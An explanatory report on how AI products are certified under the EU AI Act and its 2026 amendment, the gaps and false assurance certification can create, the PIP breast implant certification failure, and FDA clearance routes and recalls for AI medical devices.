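# Overlapping AI rules: gaps, contradictions and false assurance from certification

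## How an AI product is certified and which other laws still apply

The European Union regulates artificial intelligence mainly through one general law, the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. It follows the model that EU law has long used for toys, lifts and medical devices. Before a company sells such a product, someone checks it against a list of legal requirements. The company then declares, in writing and with a mark on the product, that the product meets them. Certification, in the broad sense, means this check and the resulting document or mark.

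An AI system certified under one law may still be used in a way that breaks another. An employer who screens job applicants with certified software still has to obey data protection and discrimination law, and a bank that uses such software still answers to its supervisor. A person harmed by the software may or may not have a claim for compensation. The problem is older than AI, since official checks have also failed to stop failures in medical devices and credit ratings.

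The AI Act's requirements for the riskiest systems do not apply yet. EU legislators postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI" (the 2026 amendment), which came into force on 27 July 2026 and also changed some of the rules on who checks what.

### The product-safety model

In EU product law, legislators write essential requirements, which set the result a product must achieve and leave engineers to work out how. Under EU toy law, for example, toys for children under three must have no parts small enough for a child to swallow or inhale. A harmonised standard gives engineers a test for this, under which a part is too small if it fits entirely inside a cylinder of set dimensions.

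Private standards bodies, chiefly CEN and its sister organisation for electrical products, CENELEC, write these standards. According to the European Commission's reply to the European Ombudsman, which investigates maladministration in EU institutions, the Commission requests a standard, the standards bodies draft it, and the Commission reviews the draft. If the review is favourable, the Commission publishes the standard's reference in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. Publication creates a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities presume a product built to the standard meets the requirements the standard covers.

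A manufacturer that relies on a cited standard is presumed to comply only with the requirements the standard covers, and an authority can rebut that presumption by showing that the product does not meet the law itself. The Commission therefore slightly overstates the effect when its reply describes such manufacturers as "automatically deemed compliant". Standards are also voluntary, so a manufacturer may prove compliance another way, though this is usually harder.

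The conformity assessment is the check a product goes through before sale. Under the procedure called internal control, the manufacturer does the whole assessment itself. For riskier products, a notified body must take part. This is a public or private testing organisation that a state has designated, and the manufacturer chooses and pays it. Toy law uses both procedures. Toymakers may assess a toy alone if they have followed harmonised standards that cover every safety requirement. Otherwise, they must submit a specimen to a notified body.

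In either case the manufacturer signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE marking on the product. The marking is the manufacturer's own statement that the product meets the EU laws that require the marking, and no authority awards it. National market surveillance authorities can test products and order them off the market, but they mostly act once the product is on sale.

### Who checks a high-risk AI system

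The AI Act reserves its full requirements for high-risk AI systems. These requirements, set out in Chapter III, Section 2, cover risk management, the quality of training data, technical documentation, logging, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops the system or markets it under its own name. The deployer, which uses the system in its own work, has fewer duties.

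Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's consolidated text of the Act, sets out two definitions that limit what any certificate under the Act can mean. Conformity assessment is the process of demonstrating whether a system fulfils the Section 2 requirements, so it does not cover any other legal requirements. The provider defines the system's "intended purpose" in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation, and has the system assessed for that purpose. If a hospital buys software for sorting X-rays by urgency and then uses it to rule out disease, it is using the software for a purpose that nobody assessed.

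An AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of how it is used. The product route applies when the system is a product covered by one of the EU laws in Annex I of the Act, or a safety component of such a product, and that law requires third-party assessment. A safety component is a part that serves to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or whose failure would endanger people or property. Under the 2026 amendment, software that only makes a product more convenient or efficient does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example of the product route.

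The other route is through Annex III, a list of uses. The Commission's examples include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates the credit of loan applicants, and systems that identify people remotely by their faces. If a provider concludes that its system poses no significant risk despite being on the list, the full requirements do not apply. The provider must document that conclusion and register the system in an EU database, and authorities may ask to see the reasoning. So for some systems, the provider also decides whether any conformity assessment takes place at all.

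Annex I has two sections. Section A now contains eleven product laws, including those on toys, lifts and medical devices. Products under these laws must meet the AI Act's requirements directly, as well as those of their own law. Section B contains the laws on aircraft, cars, trains and some other products, and since July 2026 also machinery. The AI Act's requirements do not apply directly to these products. Equivalent requirements are to be added to each sector's own law "in due course", according to the amendment's preamble, and until then manufacturers have to meet only the existing sector rules. Medical devices remain in Section A, though this is disputed.

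Article 43 of the Act lays down the conformity routes. The table combines them with the dates in the 2026 amendment.

| Type of system | Who checks before sale | AI requirements apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III, biometrics | A notified body, or the provider alone if it has applied standards or common specifications covering the requirements | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex III, all other uses | The provider alone | 2 December 2027 |
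| Annex I, Section A | Whoever the product's own law names; a manufacturer may self-assess only with standards or common specifications for every AI requirement | 2 August 2028 |
| Annex I, Section B | Whoever the sector's law names | When the sector's law absorbs them; for machinery, by 2 August 2028 |

For most Annex III uses, including hiring software and credit scoring, internal control is the only procedure. The provider checks its own quality management system, compares its own technical documentation with the Section 2 requirements, and confirms that it developed the system as documented. It then signs the declaration and affixes the CE marking. No certificate exists in these cases, because only a notified body issues one. The buyer sees the CE marking in either case, followed by the notified body's identification number if one took part.

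Biometric systems are the exception. Their providers may choose internal control only if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications, which are technical rules the Commission can adopt when standards are lacking. Otherwise a notified body must assess the system. A public market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place if police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system. The exception is narrow. Under the amendment, states will use codes to define each notified body's field of work, and the only Annex III codes are for remote identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition.

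Legislators explained in recital 125 of the AI Act why they left the rest to providers (recitals are the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles). Professional certifiers have their experience in product safety, and these AI uses carry different kinds of risk, so legislators wanted to limit outside assessment, at least at first. The concern about competence is reasonable, since a testing house that knows how to test lift cables may have little to contribute on whether a ranking of job applicants is fair. But this makes outside checks rarest where the people at risk are least able to check for themselves. A rejected applicant, for example, did not buy the software and may never learn that it existed.

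Section A products follow the procedure in their own law, with the AI requirements added. If that procedure involves a notified body, it can examine the training data, demand more tests or run its own, and as a last resort obtain access to the trained model. Some product laws let manufacturers that have followed harmonised standards assess their own products. The 2026 amendment preserves that option for products with high-risk AI only if the manufacturer has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the Section 2 requirements.

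Imagine­d here as an example, a ride-on toy has an AI component that brakes before a collision and is assumed to be high-risk. Its maker may self-assess if one set of standards covers every toy requirement and another covers every AI requirement. If even one AI requirement lacks a standard or common specification, a notified body must assess the toy. The AI component does not by itself trigger an outside assessment. If a system falls under both Section A and Annex III, the provider follows the product's procedure.

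Notified bodies that already work under a Section A product law may assess the AI requirements without a separate designation under the AI Act if the authorities have verified their independence and competence. They must still apply for that designation by 28 January 2028, about half a year before the product rules start.

The dates in the table replace the earlier dates of 2 August 2026 for Annex III and 2 August 2027 for Annex I. A high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt from the requirements unless its design changes significantly. Under the amendment, one unit lawfully sold before that date also exempts later units of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. For some years, buyers will therefore choose between products assessed under the Act and older designs that nobody has assessed under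 it, and both may be legal to sell.

### The missing standards

Self-assessment for biometrics and for products depends on standards, most of which do not exist. The Commission requested standards for high-risk AI in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated 21 October 2026). The standards bodies missed that deadline and then an extended one in August 2025. Legislators cited the delay and the slow creation of national authorities as reasons for postponing the high-risk rules.

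EN 18286 describes a quality management system for organisations that provide AI systems. CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026 and published it in July. The standard had no legal effect yet when CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced, "This standard changes everything". The presumption of conformity applies only from the day a standard's reference appears in the Official Journal, a rule that the European Commission (2026) restated that same month in a decision on standards for digital product passports.

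EN 18286 took effect on 14 October 2026, after the Official Journal published Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, an article on the Spanish engineering portal Ingenieros.es, reports that the Commission announced the citation on 19 October. The European Parliament briefing gives October as the standard's publication date, but that is the date of the citation. The presumption now exists, but only for what this standard covers.

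CEN-CENELEC link EN 18286 mainly to Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers to have a quality management system with written procedures for governance, documentation and control over the system's life cycle. These procedures apply to the organisation, and the standard sets no threshold that the product itself must pass. A company can therefore follow all of them and still release a hiring tool that ranks women too low. Article 17 is also outside Section 2, so a manufacturer who fully applies EN 18286 still lacks the standards for risk management, logging, cybersecurity and the other areas that the self-assessment option requires. Unless more standards or common specifications appear before August 2028, that option will be unusable in practice.

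When standards are late, makers of Annex I products and biometric systems have to go to a notified body, which is a stricter check, but providers of the other Annex III systems assess themselves whether or not standards exist. Without standards, these providers judge their own systems against requirements such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and decide for themselves what is appropriate.

It also matters who writes the missing standards. Private bodies are drafting them, and some of the questions they must settle are at least partly political, such as how large a difference in error rates between men and women to tolerate. ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. Outsiders have still found the process hard to follow. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudswoman,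 Teresa Anjinho, called on the Commission to make it more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### The laws that a CE marking leaves untouched

Even if all the standards existed and every provider applied them faithfully, a deployer could still break the law with a certified system. According to Recital 63 of the AI Act, classifying a system as high-risk does not mean that its use is lawful under other EU law or national law, such as rules on data protection or lie detectors. The Act also does not usually provide the legal ground that a company needs to process personal data.

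Recitals guide interpretation but do not bind by themselves. Several binding provisions support the same conclusion. Article 2 of the AI Act, in Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, leaves the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, unaffected apart from two specific provisions. The Act also does not override other EU rules on consumer protection and product safety, and member states may keep or introduce rules on AI at work that are more favourable to employees.

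Four other bodies of law recur wherever certified AI is in use:

- Data protection law governs whether and how an organisation may process information about identifiable people, and gives those people rights against it.
- Sector law, such as banking supervision or the rules on medical devices, governs how firms in a particular field must manage risk, and often has its own inspectors.
- Discrimination law forbids employers, lenders and others to treat people worse because of sex, ethnic origin and similar characteristics, and in many cases also forbids neutral-looking practices that put such groups at a disadvantage without good justification.
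- Liability law determines who must compensate an injured person, and what that person has to prove.

Product certification applies to the provider and covers a type of system before it is sold. Discrimination law usually applies to the employer or lender, after a decision about a particular person. An employer's own choices, such as which applicants to invite or what cut-off score to set, can produce an unlawful result even if the software met every requirement when it left the provider.

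The regimes are partly connected. For example, an equality body can obtain documentation that a provider drew up under the AI Act if it needs it for its own work. Under the 2026 amendment, it requests the documentation from the market surveillance authority, which must supply it without undue delay and, where necessary, get it from the provider or deployer. Documents prepared for a CE marking can therefore become evidence in a discrimination case, but only if the equality body has a reason to request them.

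### How overlapping rules fail

When several laws apply to one system, they can combine to create problems that are not visible in any single law. One such problem is a gap, meaning a harm or an actor that no applicable regime covers in practice. A rule that no authority enforces, or that a victim cannot use for lack of evidence, also leaves a gap. Gaps can be temporary, as when legislators move a product from one law to another and the new requirements take effect after the old ones lapse.

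Two duties contradict each other when an organisation cannot meet both, or can do so only through a special exception. For example, testing software for ethnic bias may require data on ethnic origin, but the GDPR generally prohibits processing such data. The AI Act therefore contains an exception, which the amendment widened.

Duplication, where two sets of rules require the same proof, is a milder problem. It adds expense and delay, and much of the 2026 amendment is meant to reduce it. Providers may include the AI Act's quality management in the system their product law already requires. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must also specify where Section A product laws protect people at least as well as particular AI Act requirements, so that the product laws can apply instead. A stronger remedy is the deeming rule, which treats compliance with one law as compliance with part of another.

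False assurance is having more confidence in a product's safety or legality than its certificate justifies. Unlike gaps and contradictions, it can occur even when the laws themselves have no flaws. The error is in what people conclude from the certificate and what they stop doing as a result.

An example with invented numbers shows how that can cause harm. Of 1,000 AI systems on offer, 100 are unsafe. With no certificate, buyers make their own checks and catch 50 of the unsafe systems, so 50 go into use. Now an assessor examines all the systems first, catches 40 of the unsafe ones and passes the other 60. If buyers keep checking at the same rate, they catch half of those 60, and 30 go into use. If buyers trust the certificate and stop checking, all 60 go into use, which is 10 more than with no certificate, even though the assessor was honest and removed 40 unsafe systems.

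If there are *U* unsafe systems, an assessor catches a share *a* of them, and buyers catch a share *b* of those the assessor misses, then *U*(1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) unsafe systems remain in use. Setting this equal to the 50 that remain without a certificate gives *b* = 1/6. Certification therefore increases the number of unsafe systems in use only if the share that buyers catch falls from one half to below one sixth.

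The certificate in this example also gives buyers useful information. If the assessor certifies all 900 safe systems, 960 systems receive a certificate and 60 of those are unsafe. That is about 6 per cent, compared with 10 per cent of all the systems on offer. A buyer is therefore right to prefer a certified system, but would be mistaken to assume that it is certain to be safe.

The figure of 30 depends on a doubtful assumption, that buyers are as good at finding the faults the assessor missed as they were at finding faults in general. If the assessor and the buyers notice the same obvious defects, the assessor's 40 may all be among the 50 that buyers would have caught anyway. Diligent buyers then find only 10 more, and 50 unsafe systems remain in use, as many as before. If they look for entirely different defects, they catch 90 between them and only 10 remain.

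The same arithmetic applies when the second check comes from another law instead of a buyer. A data protection authority adds more protection by examining a different question from the notified body than by reviewing the same file again. This also matters for deeming rules. Legislators who remove a second check as duplication are assuming that it would have caught nothing the first one missed. If they are right, firms save money and nobody is less safe, but if they are wrong, they have opened a gap that the certificate will not show.

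Real cases seldom come with such numbers, and usually nobody can say how many failures a certificate prevented. Four simpler questions can still separate a bad certificate from a good one that people misread. Did the certificate cover the product itself, the maker's paperwork, or one intended use? Who relied on it, and did they stop doing their own checks? What did it miss? What else, if anything, caught the failure, and did that happen before or after someone was harmed?

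## PIP breast implants: a valid certificate on a fraudulent product

From late 2002 until March 2010, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical gel named in its technical file. PIP mixed the substitute itself to save money, according to the French medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin. Throughout those years the German testing company TÜV Rheinland, as notified body, certified PIP's quality system, and PIP put the CE marking on its implants. The certificates were genuine, but they covered PIP's procedures and the design it had filed, and TÜV Rheinland never tested an implant.

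### What TÜV Rheinland certified

Medical devices then fell under Directive 93/42/EEC, which let makers of high-risk devices choose full quality assurance. Under this procedure, the maker documented how it designed, manufactured and inspected its products. A notified body judged whether products made this way would meet the law, and returned periodically to check whether the maker followed those procedures. EN 18286, the first harmonised standard for AI, describes a similar quality system.

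These dates come from *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a judgment of the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court. TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system in October 1997 and renewed the approval in October 2002, the month the fraud began, according to the later criminal investigation. It renewed the approval again in 2004 and 2007. In 2003 the EU moved breast implants into Class III, the highest-risk category, so PIP also had to submit its design. PIP submitted it on 25 February 2004, and TÜV Rheinland certified it 19 days later. The design file named a gel from the supplier NuSil, but by then PIP had been using a different gel in many of its implants for more than a year.

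Patients, surgeons and distributors relied on the certification, including some far outside the EU. In *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), a second judgment of the same day, the Cour de cassation held that the CE marking inspires confidence in users because its purpose is to assure them that manufacture is strictly controlled. Few users can have known that the controls did not include opening an implant.

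### Why the audits missed the gel

TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (*Schmitt*). It announced every visit and never inspected business records or ordered an examination of the implants. In the French proceedings, TÜV Rheinland counted thirteen audits, on average 11.5 months apart. Either way, PIP had time to prepare. Its staff removed evidence of the cheaper gel before the annual inspections, as Reuters reported in *Top court rules against German certifier in French breast implant case* (2018). PIP also kept purchases of that gel out of its purchasing database.

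However, PIP did not falsify its records of NuSil purchases. The purchases fell sharply from 2002, and in 2004 PIP bought none of the approved gel while making about 20,000 implants. Assuming 300 grams per implant, that output would have needed six tonnes of gel. An auditor who compared purchases with production would have had to ask where the gel came from.

TÜV Rheinland argued that this comparison is harder than it sounds. PIP bought seven other NuSil gels and made other kinds of implant, so an auditor would have had to isolate the right gel and model, then allow for old stock and cancelled orders. Auditors normally work by sampling, following a few batches through the documents and questioning staff. This argument is fair for small discrepancies but much weaker for a year with no purchases at all. Sampling was also unsuitable because PIP had prepared complete batch records showing the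 declared gel. An auditor could have sampled more of them and found the same gel recorded each time.

The auditors had other reasons for concern. They recorded serious and recurring departures from the approved quality system in sterilisation and in the handling of complaints, and they were unable to check a complaints database that PIP set up in February 2006. Auditors from TÜV Rheinland's French subsidiary, who did most of this work, played down the findings and recommended keeping the certificate. The subsidiary also managed the commercial relationship with PIP and set the notified body's fee. (Credit rating agencies, paid by the issuers they rate, face a similar conflict of interest.)

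### How the French regulator found the fraud

Doctors noticed that PIP implants were rupturing unusually often (Euronews, 2021). The French regulator (then AFSSAPS, now ANSM) inspected the factory on 16 and 17 March 2010 and found that PIP had made many implants with a different gel from the one it had declared. PIP went into liquidation on 30 March. TÜV Rheinland suspended the certificates only after the fraud was discovered.

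Inspectors had found in two days what auditors had missed for more than seven years, although the inspectors already knew that something was wrong. Public authorities had not done much better before that. AFSSAPS suspended PIP's silicone implants in December 2000 and let them back on the market four months later, after PIP supplied documents. US authorities refused to authorise the implants in May 2000, but TÜV Rheinland says nobody told it.

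Incident reporting after sale finally worked as a check, but it was slow. TÜV Rheinland cited an official French report that put the cumulative rupture rate for PIP implants at around 0.04 per cent between 2002 and 2007, in line with other makers. The report found an increase only at the end of 2009. If those figures are right, the incident data showed no sign of a problem for the first seven years of the fraud.

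Le Quotidien du Médecin put the number of women affected at 30,000 in France and 300,000 worldwide, while the trade publication FDAnews put the total at more than 400,000 in 68 countries. The regulator had at one point counted over 7,500 ruptures and 3,000 other adverse effects, and Reuters reported that about a quarter of removed implants had ruptured. The French health ministry recommended preventive removal because the implants could rupture early and the gel caused inflammation, so women with intact implants also faced another operation.

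### What a notified body owes to patients

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany on 1 December 2008 and had them removed in 2012. PIP was insolvent, so she sued TÜV Rheinland for 40,000 euros, arguing that it would have uncovered the fraud if it had checked delivery notes and invoices. Two German courts rejected her claim. The appeal court reasoned that certification was meant only to get products onto the market, not to protect patients, and that regular announced visits were enough as long as nobody suspected anything. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU's Court of Justice what the Directive required.

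The Court of Justice of the European Union found that notified bodies have no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. The Directive said that a notified body "may" visit unannounced, and the Court accepted that such bodies need some discretion. But they must also suspend or withdraw a certificate when a manufacturer no longer meets the requirements, and that duty would be meaningless if they could ignore evidence of a problem. A notified body therefore has to be alert, and when evidence indicates that a device may not comply, it must take all the steps necessary to fulfil its duties.

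The Court held, contrary to the appeal court, that the notified body's involvement is meant to protect the people who end up with the device, but that this purpose does not by itself give them a right to sue. The Directive required notified bodies to carry liability insurance but did not say when they must pay compensation, so the Court left the conditions to national law, subject to two general principles of EU law. National courts may not treat such claims less favourably than similar domestic ones, or make them practically impossible to win.

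Under this ruling, an assessor must investigate further if it finds signs of non-compliance. But in a fraud, the clearest signs may be in records that it has no general duty to open, so it may never find the evidence that would require it to investigate.

### Opposite results in Germany and France

German courts continued to dismiss claims. TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023) lists a dismissal by the Federal Court of Justice in June 2017 and more than 240 decisions in the company's favour, the last from the Darmstadt Regional Court in September 2023. However, in 2020 the Federal Court of Justice accepted that the rules on notified bodies protect patients and can support a claim for damages. Claimants in Germany could therefore sue in principle, and the obstacle was proving a breach. Courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain also rejected claims, according to the company.

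In France, the commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in November 2013 and awarded 1,700 women 3,000 euros each as a provisional payment. An appeal court overturned this in 2015, but the Cour de cassation quashed the appeal ruling in October 2018. According to Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019), a law firm's analysis, the court reasoned that TÜV Rheinland's subsidiary should have investigated further because it had stated that it checked PIP's raw-material records.

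This partly explains the split. On the facts the German courts sent to Luxembourg, TÜV Rheinland had not inspected business records, so it had seen no warning. In the French cases, auditors admitted checking the purchasing department, and the judges asked how they could have missed a year without gel purchases. Taken alone, that reasoning would reward assessors for looking at less. But the French judges also relied on the sterilisation and complaints problems, which an auditor could hardly have overlooked.

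In 2021, the appeal courts still disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland was liable. Versailles ruled for the company. Aix-en-Provence ruled against it and accepted claims from 13,456 women (Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence, *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon*, 2021). It rejected claims from another 6,205 whose documents did not establish that they had the certified model. Paris held the company liable, but only from 1 September 2006.

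On 25 May 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the finding that TÜV Rheinland and its subsidiary were at fault. It also quashed parts of the Aix and Paris judgments because the dates they set for the start of liability contradicted their own findings. The Aix judges had chosen April 2001, before the fraud began. The Paris judges had chosen September 2006, although the missing purchases dated from 2004. If TÜV Rheinland's fault began only with the audit of November 2004, when its auditors should have noticed the discrepancy, a woman who received her implants in 2003 may have no claim against it.

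The judges also allowed people outside the EU to bring claims and allowed claims for the anxiety of living with a suspect implant. According to TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), the judges sent the remaining questions to the appeal court in Lyon, whose rulings the parties could appeal again. The Cour de cassation ruled in January and June 2024 that the certifier could be liable for failing to make inspections that might have exposed the defect, according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a legal guide.

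In early 2023, almost thirteen years after the inspection, the Aix court awarded 13 women between 7,000 and just over 37,000 euros each, according to lawyers quoted in Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023). The manufacturer is normally the first target of a claim, but PIP had no money, so the certifier's ability to pay mattered.

### What the 2017 reform changed

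The affair strongly influenced the rewriting of EU device law, as Mezher (2017) noted in *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies*. The first response came in 2013, when the European Commission issued a non-binding recommendation that notified bodies carry out unannounced audits. The Medical Devices Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2017/745, which has applied since May 2021, made these audits mandatory.

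Notified bodies must now audit a manufacturer at least once a year. At least once every five years they must also visit unannounced and test samples of the product or of the production process. For Class III devices, they must also test essential materials and, where appropriate, check that the quantities of those materials made or bought match the number of finished devices. Nobody made that comparison at PIP in 2004. A lead auditor generally may not attend audits of the same manufacturer for more than three consecutive years.

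The Regulation also changed who may act as a notified body. Under the old system, a national authority could designate one largely on its own. Experts from the Commission and other member states now take part in the assessment, and the national authority must monitor the body afterwards. Manufacturers still choose and pay their notified body, and patients' claims against it still depend on national law.

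The AI Act did not copy all of this. When a notified body assesses a biometric system, Annex VII requires periodic audits and allows additional tests during them, but does not require unannounced visits. This wording is close to what the Court had to interpret in *Schmitt*. AI in medical devices follows the stricter device procedure.

It is hard to tell whether the reform has made devices safer. Legislators extended the transition, so some devices may stay on sale under certificates from the old system until the end of 2027 or 2028. Large frauds are also rare, so a few years without another case like PIP would be weak evidence of improvement even if every device had passed the new checks. A rise in reported incidents could mean worse devices or better reporting. The quantity check would very probably have exposed PIP's fraud if an auditor had carried it out, but a more careful manufacturer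 could pass it by falsifying both sets of records.

France strengthened the monitoring of implants after surgery with an order of 8 March 2024 that made its breast-implant register compulsory. ANSM's *Bilan de matériovigilance sur les prothèses mammaires* (2026) reviews the register's effect alongside incident reports from 2021 to 2024. A complete register would help the authorities trace patients and calculate rupture rates by manufacturer. It might also have helped the 6,205 women who could not document which implant they had.

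### Whether PIP was an exception

TÜV Rheinland maintains that a private assessor could not have detected a fraud that involved every level of PIP. French criminal courts recognised TÜV Rheinland as a victim of PIP, and Medtech Insight's *French Supreme Court Finalizes PIP Fraud Rulings And Executive Sentencings* (2018) describes that ruling as final. But a victim of fraud can also have been negligent, and this fraud left a contradiction in PIP's own books. The defence is good when the forgery is perfect, but much weaker when an assessor records repeated failures and still renews the certificate.

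If fraud alone explained the PIP scandal, devices from honest manufacturers should have done well under the same system. In *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*, Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016) examined 309 new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices that received a CE marking between 2005 and 2010. The United States then generally required stronger evidence of effectiveness for high-risk devices than the EU did. Of these devices, 206 won approval in both markets, and 63 per cent of those reached the EU first.

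Of the 232 devices approved first or only in the EU, 62 (27 per cent) later had a safety alert or recall, compared with 11 of the 77 (14 per cent) approved first in the US. After adjusting for differences between the devices, Hwang and colleagues calculated a hazard ratio of 2.9, meaning that at any given time after approval, a device in the EU-first group was about 2.9 times as likely to have its first alert or recall. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 1.4 to 6.2, so the rate was fairly clearly higher in the EU-first group, but how much higher is uncertain. The US-first group had only 11 events, so a few more or fewer would have changed the estimate considerably.

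The study compares two whole regulatory systems, so it cannot isolate the work of notified bodies. Companies may have launched their riskier devices in Europe because approval was easier there, which would explain some of the difference. The EU-first group also includes 103 devices without US approval, some of which American regulators might have refused. Alerts also don't measure injuries directly. A manufacturer that reports problems promptly will appear worse than one that hides them, and PIP would have looked acceptable by this measure before its fraud became known.

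Earlier comparisons were less alarming or lacked data. A consulting firm's report, funded by the American device industry, concluded that the EU and the US had similar records on serious recalls. Kramer, Xu and Kesselheim (2012) included the report in their review, *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, but noted that it had not been peer reviewed. They also described a British study in which researchers asked the makers of 192 withdrawn or recalled devices for details such as the approving body and the clinical evidence. Four makers supplied the data. Outsiders who cannot see what a notified body relied on cannot easily tell whether it issued a certificate with care.

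Defenders of the EU system can point to its speed. Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister (2014), in *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices*, found that heart devices reached the European market three to seven years before the American one. Earlier access is a large benefit to a seriously ill patient if the device works, and recall counts do not measure it. The same devices can also expose patients to years of useless or harmful treatment, and only 7 of the 27 in this sample also had US approval.

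Doctors may not use the extra years anyway. A co-author of the Hwang study told the cardiology news site TCTMD that European clinicians seemed to wait for American trial results before recommending a device (*Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts*). If so, they were treating the CE marking as permission to sell and looking elsewhere for evidence that the device worked. PIP's patients had no comparable second source, because a clinical trial would not have shown what was in the implants coming off the production line. They also didn't gain early access to a new treatment, because other manufacturers were already selling silicone implants.

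## AI medical devices cleared in the United States: what clearance shows about performance

Hwang and colleagues found that devices that reached the American market first were subject to alerts and recalls less often than devices that reached the European market first. But the strictness of American review depends on the route a device takes, and nearly all AI devices take the least demanding of the three main routes.

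The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most devices itself instead of leaving the work to private notified bodies. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires the manufacturer to supply clinical evidence, often from trials, that the device is safe and effective. The De Novo route is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. The 510(k) route, named after a section of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, requires the manufacturer to show "substantial equivalence" to a device already legally on sale, called the predicate. Both devices must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the manufacturer must also show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no different questions of safety.

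In the FDA's vocabulary, only the first route ends in "approval", and a 510(k) ends in "clearance". News reports often call all these devices "FDA-approved", which suggests clinical evidence that many of them never needed. (The route can also affect whether an injured patient may sue the manufacturer.)

| Route | What the manufacturer must show | AI devices on the FDA's list, September 2026 | Share |
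|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Substantial equivalence to a device already on sale | 1,553 | 96.2% |
| De Novo | Safety and effectiveness of a new, low- to moderate-risk kind of device | 40 | 2.5% |
| Premarket approval | Safety and effectiveness of a high-risk device, with clinical evidence | 21 | 1.3% |

These counts, from Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, total 1,614 devices, 1,230 of them in radiology. The 510(k) share has been steady, and was also 96 per cent in a study of devices authorised up to the end of 2025, summarised in AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. The true number of AI devices is probably higher, because the FDA finds entries for its list mainly by searching its public documents for AI-related terms (*Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*) and can miss devices whose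 documents do not use them.

### How a chain of equivalence works

A predicate may itself have reached the market through 510(k), by comparison with an even older predicate. An AI device can therefore reach hospitals without a prospective clinical study, meaning one that enrols patients and then follows what happens to them.

1. A company sells software that displays CT scans and lets radiologists measure lung nodules by hand. The FDA clears it as equivalent to an older image viewer.
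2. A second company adds automatic measurement, using conventional image processing. It names the first program as its predicate and checks the measurements on stored scans.
3. A third company replaces the image processing with a neural network. It names the second program as its predicate and shows, on 300 stored scans from two hospitals, that the network agrees with radiologists about as well as the older software did.
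4. A fourth company trains a different network, names the third program as its predicate and runs a similar test.

Each comparison may be reasonable, but nobody in the chain has studied whether radiologists make better decisions with the software. Quality can also slip because the standard of comparison changes with each new device. If reviewers accepted any program whose tumour detection rate was at most two percentage points below its predicate's, and the first program found 90 per cent of tumours, the fourth successor could find 82 per cent and still pass. The FDA has no such general margin, and a new device may well be better than its predicate.

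FDA reviewers look at evidence and can ask for clinical data. For software that only measures something on an image, a test on stored scans with known answers may be enough, and requiring a new trial for every product would delay useful tools. But a test on stored scans cannot show how a busy doctor reacts to the output, and the scans may come from hospitals whose scanners and patients differ from the buyer's. Healthcare Brew (2025) cites a review that found that even AI programs with strong clinical data before sale "frequently" did worse in diverse real-world settings.

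A hospital that wants to check which patients a device was tested on before buying it can read the public summary of the FDA's decision. According to the FDA, these summaries leave out most of the information that an application may contain. If a summary doesn't break down the test patients by age, sex or ethnic origin, the hospital cannot tell whether the manufacturer tested a narrow group or tested a broad one whose details were left out of the summary.

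### Recalls after clearance

Recalls offer some evidence of how cleared devices perform in use. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, checked 950 AI devices against the FDA's recall database in November 2024. They found 182 recalls affecting 60 devices (6.3 per cent). They counted each pairing of a recall number with a device as one recall, so one device could account for several. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the recalls, and delayed or lost functions another 44.

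Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43 per cent) came within a year of clearance, about twice the proportion that earlier research found for 510(k) devices in general. The 43 per cent is a share of recalls, not of devices. An estimated 96.6 per cent of devices had no recall after one year, and 91.8 per cent had none after five.

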